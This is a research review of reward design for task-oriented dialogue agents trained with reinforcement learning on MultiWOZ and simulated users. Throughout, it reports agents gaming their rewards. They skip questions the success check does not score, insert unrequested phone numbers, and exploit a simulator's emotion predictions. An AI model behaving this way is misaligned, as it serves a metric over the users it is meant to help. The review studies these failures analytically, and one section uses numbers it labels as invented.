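MTTOD scores highest on recorded conversations, but UBAR overtakes it with the simulator. Reinforcement learning on task success then raised MTTOD's score to 97.1 per cent, averaged over five runs, but its sentences became less predictable and its conversations less coherent. In one example, the user asks for the postcode and phone number of a restaurant called Cote, and the agent's reply begins "Cote is cb21uf", which addresses the request but is an unnatural way to give a postcode.

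Both language measures are rough, because human conversations score about the same as the trained agent's or lower. Higher success didn't always come with stranger sentences, as the run with the highest success, 98.5 per cent, had the same sentence score as the supervised model.

Cheng and colleagues also tried adding each measure to the reward. Over the five runs in their appendix, adding the sentence score lowered average success to 90.8 per cent, slightly below the supervised model's. Adding coherence lowered it to 88.8 per cent and did not improve coherence, which was about 93.5.

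The 97.1 per cent is hard to interpret because reinforcement learning updated the simulator as well as the agent, with the same success reward for both. The simulator could have learned to make requests that the agent handles well. Cheng and colleagues report the trained agent's results only with the trained simulator, the kind of test that Paek had criticised.

### An evaluator learned from recordings

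Building a simulator for every new database is laborious. In *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lubis and colleagues instead trained a network, called a critic, to estimate an agent's success from recorded conversations. The reinforcement learning is offline, meaning the critic learns from a fixed dataset and the agent holds no new conversations.

The critic estimates Q(s, a), the discounted final reward to expect after reply a in situation s. It also receives the user's goal. At the end of a recorded conversation, the target for its estimate is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. At earlier turns, the target is

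r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the immediate reward (zero before the end), γ is the discount, s′ is the next recorded situation and π(s′) is the reply that the tested agent would give there. Repeated updates carry the final reward back to earlier turns. The agent's score is the average estimate over the opening turns of the test set.

Each estimate covers only one new reply, and everything before that reply comes from the original conversation, so the critic's input never includes a user answering a question that wasn't asked. But the estimate can be far too high for replies unlike those in the data. Lubis and colleagues reduce this risk by running the network several times, with a different random part switched off each time, and keeping the lowest estimate.

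The critic was compared with other measures on four agents, including a new version of LAVA trained on a critic's estimates instead of the success check.

| Agent | Recorded success | Critic | Simulator success | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 67.2% | 52.45 | 83.3% | 90.75% |
| LAVA, trained with a critic | 73.4% | 51.76 | 45.3% | 63.00% |
| LAVA, trained on the check | 94.8% | 48.95 | 40.0% | 63.25% |
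| HDSA | 74.5% | 49.00 | 25.9% | 55.25% |

The closest comparison is between the two versions of LAVA. The version trained on the success check had a recorded success rate 21 points higher than the other, but did no better with people. The versions also differ in their codes and supervised training, so the reward may not be the only reason for these results.

The critic's scores correlate with success among people at 0.755, while the recorded success rate correlates negatively. With only four agents, two unrelated measures would give a correlation at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time. The simulator's correlation of 0.991 is much stronger evidence, because unrelated measures would give one that extreme only about 1% of the time. However, the simulator underestimated every agent's success, by 7 to 29 points.

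The critic also detects evasive replies poorly, at least in the conversation where LAVA answered a question about stars with a phone number. After that reply, its estimate fell from 0.473 to 0.457. The largest fall, from 0.446 to 0.421, came three turns later, when the user asked for a reference number and LAVA gave it. The critic learned to predict the success of whole conversations, so it was not directly trained to lower its estimate when a question went unanswered.

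### Language models as judges and users

Evaluations increasingly use language models for both roles. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) describes TD-EVAL, a 2025 method in which a language model judges individual turns as well as whole dialogues. Its judgements match human preferences better on MultiWOZ and on Tau-Bench, a test for customer-service agents. Judging each turn could catch a phone number given in answer to a question about stars.

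Language-model judges need checking too. *ATOD* (2026), a benchmark for conversations with several interdependent tasks, acknowledges that using language models to both write and mark the test risks circularity. Replacing the judge with a model from another family lowered one accuracy measure by 1.8 points on medium dialogues and 3.4 on complex ones. This agreement is reassuring, but both judges could be missing the same errors.

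*SimulatorArena* (2025) tests whether simulated users rate language models as people do. It contains 909 conversations between 107 participants and nine models. The tasks are maths tutoring and document writing, so the results may not carry over to booking.

### One question for each slot

The success rates in these studies do not show which questions an agent stopped answering, but a small test could. The tester cuts off recorded conversations after the clerk has offered a train or hotel, adds a question about one slot, and has the agent write a single reply. The supervised model and the policy after reinforcement learning receive the same questions. Each test ends after one reply, so no later user line can contradict it.

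The tester then counts how often the reply gives the requested fact. A script can do this if every slot has its own placeholder. If one placeholder stands for both departure and arrival times, a person has to read the replies.

The following numbers are invented, with 200 questions per slot:

| Measure | Counts towards success | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on MultiWOZ | – | 60% | 80% |
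| Answers: train number | Yes | 70% | 96% |
| Answers: hotel phone | Yes | 74% | 97% |
| Answers: hotel postcode | Yes | 72% | 95% |
| Answers: arrival time | No | 71% | 38% |
| Answers: travel time | No | 66% | 29% |
| Answers: hotel stars | No | 69% | 41% |
| Answers: hotel parking | No | 68% | 35% |

Here the success rate rises by 20 points, while the share of questions answered falls by 28 to 37 points for every unscored slot. With 200 questions, a change of less than about 10 points could be chance, but falls this large are unlikely to be. The average over all seven slots drops only from 70 to 62 per cent, which hides most of these falls, so the tester should report each slot separately.

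The tester should also count facts the user didn't ask for, such as a phone number in reply to the question about parking. Otherwise an agent that recites the whole database entry every time would get a perfect score.

A third model would help identify the cause. It would start from the same supervised model and receive the same amount of further training, but by imitation. If its answers about arrival times and parking became equally rare, the success reward would not be the cause.

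## Rewarding each turn instead of the whole dialogue

The success reward gives every reply in a dialogue the same credit, even one that ignores the user's question. Several research groups have tried to fix this by scoring individual turns or words. Their agents passed the success check more often, mostly without lowering BLEU scores, and people tended to prefer their replies. However, two of these methods learn the turn reward with a network that is trained on the success check's scores and doesn't take the user's question as input.

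### Learning a turn reward from pairs of dialogues

A supervised model that imitates recorded conversations spends much of its training on pleasantries, because nearly every conversation ends with them, although they contribute little to a booking. CASPI, the method in Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2022), *[CASPI] Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented Dialogue*, estimates how much each turn contributes and trains the agent accordingly.

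It first needs dialogues of different quality. Ramachandran and colleagues split the training data in ten different ways and trained a small network by imitation on each split. After every pass through its data, the network wrote replies for the conversations it had not trained on. Early passes gave poor replies and later ones better replies. A script then scored each dialogue τ with

M(τ) = Inform + Success + λ · BLEU.

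With λ = 2, this is exactly twice the MultiWOZ combined score.

The next step is to train a reward network, which gives each turn a number between 0 and 1. R(τ) is the sum of these numbers over a dialogue. The probability that the network prefers dialogue τ₁ to dialogue τ₂ is

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = φ(R(τ₁)) / [ φ(R(τ₁)) + φ(R(τ₂)) ],

where φ is either the exponential function or the identity, φ(x) = x. The identity worked better. Training pushes this probability towards M(τ₁) / [M(τ₁) + M(τ₂)], the first dialogue's share of the two scores.

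Suppose both dialogues make a suitable offer and have a BLEU of 20, but only the first passes the success check. With λ = 2, their scores are 240 and 140, so the target is 0.63. The network meets this target if, for example, its rewards for the turns add up to 3.0 in the first dialogue and 1.75 in the second.

A single pair doesn't determine how to divide the 3.0 among the turns. But the network gives identical turns identical rewards, so if two versions of a dialogue differ in only one reply, the difference in their totals must come from that reply. Many such comparisons can show which turns matter. In one printed conversation, the turn that makes the booking gets the highest reward. The turn that supplies the information for it comes next, and a closing pleasantry gets roughly a tenth as much.

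### Imitating some replies more than others

The last step is to train the agent. In CASPI's most successful version, the agent is MinTL, a system built on the pre-trained language model BART. It never learns from replies of its own. It imitates the human clerks, as in supervised training, but with a weight on each reply. The loss is

−Σₜ Gₜ · log π(xₜ | cₜ),

where xₜ is the clerk's reply at turn t, cₜ is the context, and Gₜ adds up the learned rewards from turn t onwards, discounting later ones.

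Weighted imitation of clerks' replies protects the agent's English, because clerks don't write strings of placeholders and the agent has nothing else to imitate. It also partly protects direct answers. If clerks have given several kinds of reply in the same context, weighted imitation gives each kind a probability proportional to its share of the clerks' replies multiplied by its weight.

In the constructed example of the tourist who asks when her train arrives, suppose the clerks' replies and the learned weights are as follows:

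| Reply | Share among clerks | Weight | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train number only | 5% | 0.9 | 11% |
| Arrival time only | 60% | 0.1 | 14% |
| Both | 35% | 0.9 | 75% |

The tourist's chance of learning the arrival time falls only from 95 to 89 per cent, and further training does not lower it, whereas the policy gradient kept making the direct answer less likely until it had almost disappeared. But the small drop depends on how the clerks answered. If they had given only the train number 30 per cent of the time, only the arrival time 50 per cent and both 20 per cent, the same weights would cut the tourist's chance from 70 to 46 per cent.

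"Safe" in CASPI's name refers to the goal that, with high probability, the new policy's expected learned reward should be at most a small margin below the clerks'. To help achieve this, a second version of CASPI, built on DAMD, also limits how far the policy can move from an estimate of the clerks' behaviour. The guarantee doesn't cover anything that the learned reward leaves out.

### From pairs to ranked lists

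In *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023) compare more than two dialogues at a time, which gives the reward network more information at each step. RewardNet, one of the two losses they propose, extends CASPI's formula to N dialogues. It compares each dialogue's share of the total score with its share of the total learned reward.

RewardMLE uses only the order of the dialogues. If τ₁ is the best of N and τ_N the worst, the network maximises the probability of that order:

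P = ∏ᵢ φ(R(τᵢ)) / [ φ(R(τᵢ)) + φ(R(τᵢ₊₁)) + … + φ(R(τ_N)) ].

The formula treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best dialogue from the whole list, then of the best from the remainder, and so on. Suppose three dialogues have total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and φ is the exponential function. The first choice then has a probability of 0.67 and the second has a probability of 0.73, so the probability of the whole order is their product, 0.49.

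Feng and colleagues re-ran CASPI on MultiWOZ and got an average combined score of 104.78, lower than the 108.05 that Ramachandran and colleagues had reported as the median of five runs. RewardNet scored 106.27 with three dialogues per list, and RewardMLE scored 106.40 with five. MinTL, which has no learned reward, scored 97.78. Most of the improvement over MinTL therefore comes from having a turn reward, and ranked lists add between one and two points.

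These agents also learned by weighted imitation. Feng and colleagues then added a policy-gradient term that scores the agent's own replies with the reward network, which raised the scores slightly, to 106.83 and 106.54. With this term, the agent could exploit errors in the reward network, although the weighted imitation continued alongside it and BLEU stayed at about 18.

They suggest that RewardMLE is more robust when the scores may be inaccurate. That is plausible for random errors, which often leave the order of two dialogues unchanged. But the success check leaves out the same things every time. If it ranks a dialogue in which the system ignores questions about parking above one in which the system answers them, the order that RewardMLE learns from is wrong too.

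### A reward network without the user's question

At each turn, both reward networks receive the user's goal, the dialogue state and the agent's reply or abstract act. The dialogue state holds only the user's constraints, so the input omits her latest question. It also omits her next message, which might show that she is annoyed.

If the goal and dialogue state are the same, the network assigns the same reward for giving the phone number whether the user asked for it or asked about parking. It can learn that a phone number is valuable when the goal requests one, but not that it is a bad answer to a question about parking.

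The network would need the question in its input, and it would also need dialogues in which ignoring the question lowered the score. BLEU penalises this slightly, because an evasive reply usually shares fewer words with the clerk's. Inform and success do not penalise it when the question is about a slot that the check leaves out.

### Rewards for single words

*KRLS* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares the agent's words directly with the clerk's. At each position in a recorded reply, the model receives the clerk's words up to that point and samples the next one. A word that matches the clerk's scores 1. A wrong word scores −1 if the clerk used a key token there, such as the placeholder for an address. For any other wrong word, the score is the probability that a supervised model assigns to it. The method multiplies the scores of key tokens by a factor μ above 1 and rescales the results.

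Suppose the clerk wrote "it arrives at [value_time]" and the developers count this placeholder as a key token. With μ = 5, the agent scores 5 for the right placeholder and −5 for the train number, before rescaling. This reward penalises the shortcut directly, even though the success check does not cover arrival times.

However, the reward compares the agent's reply with the clerk's, so an agent that gives the postcode before the phone number loses points if the clerk gave the phone number first. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent can hardly learn replies very different from those in the data.

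KRLS combines this word-level reward with a final reward for the whole reply, and an ablation can separate their effects. With supervised training alone, the agent succeeded 77.4 per cent of the time. The final reward raised this to 77.9 per cent, and adding the word-level reward raised it to 80.3. KRLS trains only the wording, because the agent first chooses an abstract act, which it learns to do by imitation. When Yu and colleagues supplied the correct dialogue state, success rose to 83.7 per cent, and when they also supplied the clerk's act, it rose to 90.9. Many of the remaining failures therefore came from deciding what to say.

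Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding What Matters*, reward both understanding and answering while the agent writes. As it generates the dialogue state, it earns more for each constraint it records correctly. As it generates its act and reply, it earns more for each requested item it includes. The second reward is

R = (k / n) · exp(−β · m / n),

where n is the number of items requested in the current turn, k is the number that the agent has given and m is the number still missing. If the user wants a phone number and a postcode and the agent gives only one of them, then with β = 1 it earns ½ · e^(−½), or about 0.30. Giving both earns 1.

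Because the reward compares items turn by turn, a phone number given three turns too early doesn't count as an answer. The reward covers only items on a predefined list of requestable slots. Du and colleagues describe the exponential factor as a penalty for the difference between generated and requested values, but the printed formula counts only missing items. A reply that gives the phone number, the postcode and three facts nobody asked for would still earn 1. A separate KL penalty against the supervised model discourages such additions if they are rare in human replies.

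The larger of their two agents had a success rate of 81.8 per cent after imitation. Adding the understanding reward alone, which gives no credit for the content of a reply, raised the rate to 87.5 per cent, while using both rewards raised it to 92.4 per cent.

### A bonus for each wanted slot

The agent in *JoTR* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is trained on conversations with a rule-based user simulator instead of recorded ones. It generates abstract dialogue acts word by word and receives a reward of 80 for a successful dialogue, −40 for a failed one and −1 for every turn. A dialogue succeeds only if the agent meets all the user's requests and any booking fits the user's constraints.

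The researchers added a bonus to this reward, a technique called reward shaping. The agent gets λ for each slot it provides from the user's list of requests, and −1 for any other slot. The same rule applies when it asks the user for a constraint.

If the user wants a slot with probability q, giving it earns the agent λq − (1 − q) on average, which is positive when q is above 1 / (λ + 1). With λ = 3, the researchers' choice, the agent gains on average by giving any slot that the user wants with a probability above one in four. With λ = 7, the threshold falls to one in eight. Kwan and colleagues warn that higher values of λ encourage the agent to attempt many actions in a single turn, because the reward for one correct action offsets the penalties for several wrong ones.

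On MultiWOZ, the success rate with the simulator was 67 per cent after imitation, 89 per cent after reinforcement learning without the bonus and 93 per cent with it. Dialogues took about ten turns with or without the bonus. In one published conversation, only the agent trained with the bonus gives a guesthouse's phone number before the user asks for it. The researchers present this as helpful initiative. It resembles LAVA's tendency to add phone numbers, but JoTR loses a point whenever the number isn't on the user's list.

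The version published the following year, Kwan (2024; *JoTR*), reports that the agent's actions were 34 per cent more diverse than those of earlier models on one benchmark and 37 per cent more diverse on the other. The difference could arise because JoTR composes its own acts, whereas some earlier agents pick from a fixed list. Since the comparison is with other models, it doesn't show whether the bonus, or reinforcement learning in general, made the agent's choices more or less varied. That would require a count before and after training, like the one Zhao and colleagues made for the negotiating agent.

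### Weighing success against BLEU

Some groups keep a reward based on success but add BLEU to it:

r = α · S + (1 − α) · B.

Here S is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and B is BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example of the arrival time, suppose the clerk gave only the time, so that the direct answer has the highest BLEU:

| Reply | S | B | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
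| Train number only | 1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Arrival time only | 0 | 0.6 | **0.54** | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0.4 | 0.46 | **0.70** | **0.88** | 1 |

The direct answer scores highest if α is below one sixth. Above that, the reply with both facts scores highest, though at α = 1 it ties with the evasive reply. In this example, even a small weight on BLEU breaks the tie in the user's favour, although the lead is only 0.06 at α = 0.8. But BLEU can also rank a fluent but evasive reply above a good answer, and as Vlastelica and colleagues objected, the data don't determine the right weight.

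*Improving Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogue System with Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses this sum, plus a constant of 1, to train a small version of GPT-2 alongside imitation. Because of the constant, training also makes failing replies more likely, though less strongly than passing ones. In the published comparison of weights, the best result has α = 0.8. With the weight of the reinforcement loss fixed at 3, BLEU was 17.00 at α = 0.7, 16.80 at 0.8 and 17.24 at 0.9. BLEU was highest where it had the least weight, so the differences may be mostly noise.

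In one encouraging published example, a user asks for the price, travel time and departure time of a train. The baseline, UBAR, gives the price, states the departure time twice and leaves out the travel time. The agent trained with the combined reward gives all three and adds the train number, even though none of the three requested facts counts towards the success check.

### What rose with the success rate

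As before, dividing the success rate by the inform rate shows how often an agent that made a suitable offer also gave every required placeholder. Each cell in the table below gives the figure for the comparison model trained by imitation, then the figure for the agent trained with the new reward.

| Reward | Inform | Success | BLEU | Success ÷ inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASPI | 84.9 → 94.6 | 74.9 → 85.6 | 17.9 → 18.0 | 88% → 90% |
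| RewardNet with policy gradient | 84.9 → 92.6 | 74.9 → 84.3 | 17.9 → 18.4 | 88% → 91% |
| KRLS | 86.0 → 89.2 | 77.4 → 80.3 | 18.9 → 19.0 | 90% → 90% |
| Step-by-step reward | 86.0 → 96.1 | 81.8 → 92.4 | 17.2 → 17.2 | 95% → 96% |
| Success plus BLEU | 93.7 → 95.2 | 82.0 → 84.6 | 17.6 → 16.8 | 88% → 89% |

The rows use different versions of the data and script, so only the changes within a row are comparable. In the last column, no agent gained more than three points, whereas Zhao and colleagues' word-by-word agent had gained 13. The newer agents seem to have improved mainly by making more suitable offers.

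Better understanding of the user explains at least part of this, since these agents have to work out the dialogue state themselves. Feng and colleagues and Du and colleagues both report more accurate dialogue states than the earlier systems they compare with. But an agent also scores higher on the recorded test if it names a venue in as many replies as possible, and the inform rate doesn't separate this habit from better understanding.

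### Evidence beyond the success check

Five of the six projects also asked people to judge the agents:

| Method | Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASPI | 10 people rated 100 turns | MinTL, DAMD, SimpleTOD, LAVA | Most appropriate; about as fluent as MinTL |
| Ranked lists | 10 people rated 50 turns | CASPI, GPT-Critic | More appropriate and more fluent |
| KRLS | 3 crowd workers compared replies at each of 50 turns | The supervised model | Preferred in 59% of judgements, against 29% |
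| Step-by-step reward | 6 people rated 50 turns | SPACE-3, GALAXY | More appropriate; as fluent as SPACE-3 |
| JoTR | 3 people held 50 conversations with each version | The same agent after imitation only | 92% success, against 66% |

JoTR has the strongest evidence, because people held whole conversations with it and the success rates were close to those with the simulator. The gain over imitation is too large to be chance. The contribution of the bonus is less certain, because people still succeeded in 84 per cent of conversations with the version that lacked the bonus, a difference of four conversations out of 50.

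The crowd workers also compared KRLS directly with the supervised model it started from. They more often found KRLS's replies more informative (61 per cent against 27) and more appropriate (55 against 31). They preferred the supervised model's fluency more often, but this difference was not significant.

Du and colleagues collected their ratings on In-Car, a set of conversations with a car assistant, not on MultiWOZ. The success measure for In-Car also depends on precision, so unnecessary facts can lower it. Their larger agent scored 86.1 on it, ahead of GALAXY's 83.6, which suggests that the agent did not simply list everything. They give no In-Car score for their model before reinforcement learning.

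None of these tests separately measures how agents handle questions about slots that the success check ignores, such as parking. An agent could therefore improve on average and still answer fewer of these questions.

Ramachandran and colleagues found shortcuts in their own agents, especially those trained on little data. One agent booked a taxi before it knew the destination or the departure time. Others gave long replies with more information than the user needed, to avoid missing a requested item. The researchers attribute both habits to gaps in the automatic measures.

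They also trained CASPI on only 5 per cent of MultiWOZ. It had higher inform and success rates than DAMD trained on all the data, but people rated its replies as less appropriate. To improve the replies, they had a person who could read the user's question compare pairs of replies in 40 dialogues, and mixed these judgements with the automatic scores when training the reward network. A new agent trained with this reward did better than the first on appropriateness and fluency, and its replies were about as appropriate as DAMD's. The test was small, with three people and 24 dialogues.

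## Adding the user's reaction to the success reward

A tourist who asks about parking and gets a phone number may well complain in her next message, but a script that searches for placeholders doesn't register complaints. Some researchers have therefore combined the success reward with an estimate of the user's reaction. A language model called LUSTER succeeded slightly more often when trained with both rewards than with the success reward alone. However, the reactions came from a simulator, and a policy can learn to get good reactions from a simulator without helping anyone.

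### Blending success with estimated satisfaction

In *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, Ultes and Maier (2021) used a rule-based simulator to train restaurant-search policies that chose abstract acts. A classifier estimated satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. It was trained on 200 calls to a Pittsburgh bus information line, which experts had rated turn by turn. Its inputs, such as the speech recogniser's output and the system's last action, were not specific to buses. Averaged across the five ratings, it classified 44 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 69 per cent for people and 20 per cent for guessing. Most of its errors were off by one point.

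The reward for a dialogue is

R = w · 20 · S + (1 − w) · 5 · (q − 1) − T,

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, q is the estimated rating at the end, T is the number of turns and w is the weight on success. A second version multiplies the satisfaction term by S as well, so that a pleasant failure earns nothing. With w = 0.6, a failed dialogue of eight turns with a perfect rating earns 0 under the plain sum and −8 under the gated one.

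Each row gives averages over five policies, with 200 simulated dialogues per policy:

| Weight on success | Success, plain | Satisfaction, plain | Success, gated | Satisfaction, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 2.58 | 80% | 2.75 |
| 0.3 | 83% | 2.50 | 85% | 2.79 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 2.34 | 88% | 2.54 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.96 | 87% | 2.31 |

Ultes and Maier recommend a weight of 0.6, which raises satisfaction moderately with little or no loss of success. How much the gate contributes is less clear. At a weight of 1 the two formulas are identical, yet their results differ by 3 points of success and 0.35 points of satisfaction. Each policy learned all the weights at once, so differences between training runs could account for much of the gate's apparent advantage.

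To find out what the policies had learned, the researchers gave each one the same 252 artificial dialogue states and recorded its action. The states varied in how certain the system was about the type of food, the area and the price range. A policy weighted entirely towards satisfaction and one weighted entirely towards success chose the same action in 69 per cent of the states. Where they differed, the satisfaction policy tended to confirm a value it already had, while the success policy tended to ask for a new one.

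Ultes and Maier conclude that careful confirmation makes users more satisfied. That may be true on a noisy line, but Walker had reviewed evidence that constant confirmation annoys people. The estimator could also have scored confirmations highly because they accompanied good ratings on the bus line, in which case the policy learned the estimator's bias. Only a test with people could separate these explanations, which the researchers left for later work.

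### Phone numbers nobody asked for

*Infusing Emotions into Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2024) replaces the single rating at the end of the dialogue with a reaction after every turn. Its agent, EmoLoop, is a pipeline of separate components. The policy receives the user's emotion as an input, chooses a tone along with each act, and learns from both task success and the simulated user's emotion. SimpleLoop is the same pipeline without the emotional parts, trained on success alone.

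Feng's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Towards Emotionally Intelligent Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, includes some of the two agents' conversations with people. In one, SimpleLoop recommends a museum and gives its phone number. When the user asks for the address and postcode, SimpleLoop gives the postcode and repeats the phone number but leaves out the address.

SimpleLoop apparently did this often. In a later comparison, Feng and colleagues counted 3,628 different words in its replies, against 2,256 in EmoLoop's, and attributed the high count to frequent, unnecessary phone numbers. Every phone number counted as a new word, so the larger vocabulary was not the sign of varied language that it usually is.

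EmoLoop's lower count suggests that the emotional parts reduced the habit, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra input and output. The habit didn't disappear entirely. When a user asked for a hotel's phone number, EmoLoop also gave the area and postcode. When another asked why it was apologising, it apologised again and offered a number to call.

### How LUSTER learns

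LUSTER, the language model mentioned earlier whose replies became less accurate as its success rate rose, has about 3 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues (not the group behind RewardNet) first posted the work in 2025. At each turn, the model labels the user's emotion, updates the dialogue state, queries the database, chooses its dialogue acts and one of five tones, and writes the reply. It uses no placeholders, so it has to copy phone numbers and times correctly.

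After supervised training on MultiWOZ conversations with emotion labels, LUSTER trains with a simulated user that receives only the text of each reply. A separate network converts this text into dialogue acts and slots, but it makes some mistakes and is likely to misinterpret an unclear reply. The simulator then produces the user's next message and emotion.

For the emotion reward, LUSTER drafts six replies to the same message. The simulator's reaction to each draft counts as +1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The reward compares a draft with the others:

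rₜ = (m − mean of m) / standard deviation of m,

where m is the score of the reaction at turn t. If all six drafts get the same reaction, the method discards them.

The success reward is +80 for a successful dialogue and −40 for a failed one, with −1 for every turn before the end. Two critic networks spread it over the turns. One estimates the value Q of an act, like the critic described earlier, and the other estimates V, the reward to expect before the act. Their difference, A = Q − V, measures how much better the act is than the policy's average choice. The combined reward is

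Rₜ = ρ · Aₜ + rₜ, with ρ = 0.1.

Success still matters despite the small ρ, because the two terms have different scales. Success is worth 120 points more than failure, so an act that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points adds about 12 to A and 1.2 to the combined reward.

The emotion term can easily outweigh that. Suppose five drafts get a pleased reaction from the simulator and the sixth gets a neutral one. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a lone exception, so the five score about +0.45 each and the sixth about −2.24. Even though nothing was wrong with the neutral draft, it would have to raise the chance of success by more than 20 points relative to the others to make up the difference.

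Unlike CASPI's reward network, LUSTER's critics receive the user's latest message. A critic could therefore learn that a phone number is a poor answer to a question about parking, if leaving the question unanswered makes success less likely. But the critic that scores the reply receives only an abstract act, such as informing the user of a train's arrival time, without the value or the wording. It therefore gives the same estimate whether the arrival time in the reply is right or wrong.

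### What each reward changed

The concept error rate measures how often information goes missing from a reply or appears in it without a basis. Feng and colleagues tested each reward separately and both together. The results for Llama, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, are from the current version of the paper, and those for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini are from the first version:

| Training | Success, Llama | Concept error, Llama | Success, Phi | Concept error, Phi |
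|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with emotion labels | 54.7% | 1.50% | 47.5% | 1.38% |
| Success reward added | 56.9% | 1.89% | 50.8% | 1.51% |
| Emotion reward added | 49.0% | 2.19% | 49.8% | 1.79% |
| Both rewards added | 58.0% | 1.71% | 51.2% | 1.77% |

Combining the two rewards gave the highest success rate on each model, but it beat the success reward alone by only 1.1 points for Llama and 0.4 for Phi. The first version of the paper reports 3,000 simulated dialogues per system, and with that many, a difference of less than about 2.5 points could easily be chance.

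The emotion reward on its own lowered Llama's success rate by 5.7 points and raised Phi's by 2.3. Llama's drop is too large to be due to chance in the test dialogues, although another training run might have given a different result. A possible cause is that the emotion reward scores only the user's next reaction. A cheerful reply that postpones a necessary question can get a good reaction now but cause the booking to fail five turns later.

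The accuracy results are more consistent, with all six trained versions having a higher concept error rate than the supervised model they started from. With the success reward alone, Llama's rate rose by about a quarter. The critic's input may be part of the reason, because the success reward can't single out a reply with a wrong value. Adding the emotion reward reduced Llama's error rate from 1.89 to 1.71 per cent but increased Phi's from 1.51 to 1.77 per cent. Feng and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as mixed.

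The concept error rate is also a poor measure of responsiveness. If a user asks when her train arrives and LUSTER gives the correct train number instead, the response contains no invented information. The missing arrival time counts as an error only if LUSTER had selected it for inclusion.

### Pleasing a simulated user

Feng and colleagues also trained a model to write replies directly, without a database. It invented its facts and completed only 20.5 per cent of tasks. Yet its average sentiment score, based on the simulated user's emotions, was 0.368, higher than the 0.345 scored by the best version of LUSTER on Phi. The simulator receives only words, so a confident invented answer can score as well as a true one. Training on sentiment alone would do little to encourage an agent to consult the database.

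Feng's thesis shows how the emotion reward changed EmoLoop's tone. After supervised training, EmoLoop used its five tones about as often as the human clerks did. After reinforcement learning, it was more often enthusiastic or appreciative and less often apologetic or compassionate. Feng interprets this as a strategy for drawing positive emotions from the simulated user. This strategy may suit a user whose booking has just gone through, but a user who learns that a hotel is full might prefer an apology.

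The simulator's emotion predictions are also unreliable, with a macro F1 score of 52.1 out of 100 on human conversations. For each emotion, F1 combines the share of cases the simulator finds with the share of its labels that are correct, and macro F1 averages these scores. The thesis calls simulated sentiment "inherently noisy" as a measure of whether a reply is emotionally appropriate. Random noise would mostly slow training, but the policy could exploit a consistent error, such as overly positive reactions to exclamations. Chat models that learn from real users' reactions avoid the simulator's errors, but real users can also react well to bad answers.

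Combining the rewards limits this kind of exploitation, because an agent that is merely cheerful will fail its tasks. But the combination didn't reliably improve simulated users' sentiment. On Phi, sentiment was 0.310 after supervised training, 0.324 with the success reward alone, 0.345 with the emotion reward alone and 0.316 with both.

### Results with people

In a trial with paid participants, Feng and colleagues compared LUSTER with EmoLoop and with a supervised version of LUSTER that had no emotion labels. Participants judged success by answering a single yes-or-no question on whether the system had found what they were looking for, provided all the information they needed and, for bookings, given a reference number. An agent that ignored questions about parking should do badly on this measure, even if it would pass a scripted check.

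The supervised version succeeded in 86 of 98 dialogues (87.8 per cent) and LUSTER in 90 of 99 (90.9 per cent). The trial gives no sign that training made LUSTER less useful, but with so few dialogues the 95 per cent confidence interval for the three-point difference is roughly −5 to +12, which allows for a small loss as well as a substantial gain. The researchers report significant improvements only over EmoLoop, a much older kind of system tested in 86 dialogues. The trial also can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the emotion labels.

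The conversations show where LUSTER behaved differently. In one, it carried a question about a postcode and phone number over into a request for a train. When the user objected, it recovered reasonably by apologising and offering a train. In another, a user who already had the information she needed wrote "ok cool thanks!", and LUSTER asked for her travel day, departure point and destination. Feng and colleagues classify this as redundant clarification. Asking for missing details is often useful, but here LUSTER did it automatically.

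Language models also judged pairs of simulated conversations for the first version of the paper. GPT-4o-mini preferred LUSTER to its supervised starting point in 60.6 per cent of 500 pairs and DeepSeek-R1 in 51.4 per cent, with some ties. In one example printed in the paper, the supervised model gives a restaurant's postcode without its name, whereas LUSTER gives both, which is a real improvement. But GPT-4o-mini also rated LUSTER's ending as more polite because it added "goodbye", so politeness may explain some of its preference.

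### Why the replies narrowed so little

With the success reward alone, the number of different words LUSTER on Phi used rose from 1,928 to 2,048, and its replies grew from 11.3 to 12.4 tokens (words or parts of words). The negotiating agent, by contrast, collapsed from 109 replies to five. LUSTER's longer replies could contain unnecessary facts, but Feng and colleagues don't report how many. The first version of their paper doesn't discuss over-optimisation, though its comment on SimpleLoop's phone numbers comes close to describing it.

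The success check was probably harder to exploit than the MultiWOZ script. In one published example, the user's goal includes finding out a train's travel time, and the evaluator counts the dialogue as successful because LUSTER provides it. The MultiWOZ script would have ignored the travel time. The simulator also has to understand a reply before the conversation can continue, so LUSTER would make no progress by replying with a string of train numbers.

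However, neither feature fully explains the result, because SimpleLoop also learned from success in conversations with the same simulator and still recited phone numbers. With a reactive user, a policy loses reward for leaving a question unanswered, but not for adding an extra fact unless the user reacts badly to it.

LUSTER also started from a much stronger language model than SimpleLoop's policy. A model that already assigns high probability to relevant replies rarely produces odd ones that reinforcement learning could reward. However, the models behind LUSTER still failed about half of their simulated dialogues before reinforcement learning, so changing their behaviour could still have raised the reward considerably.

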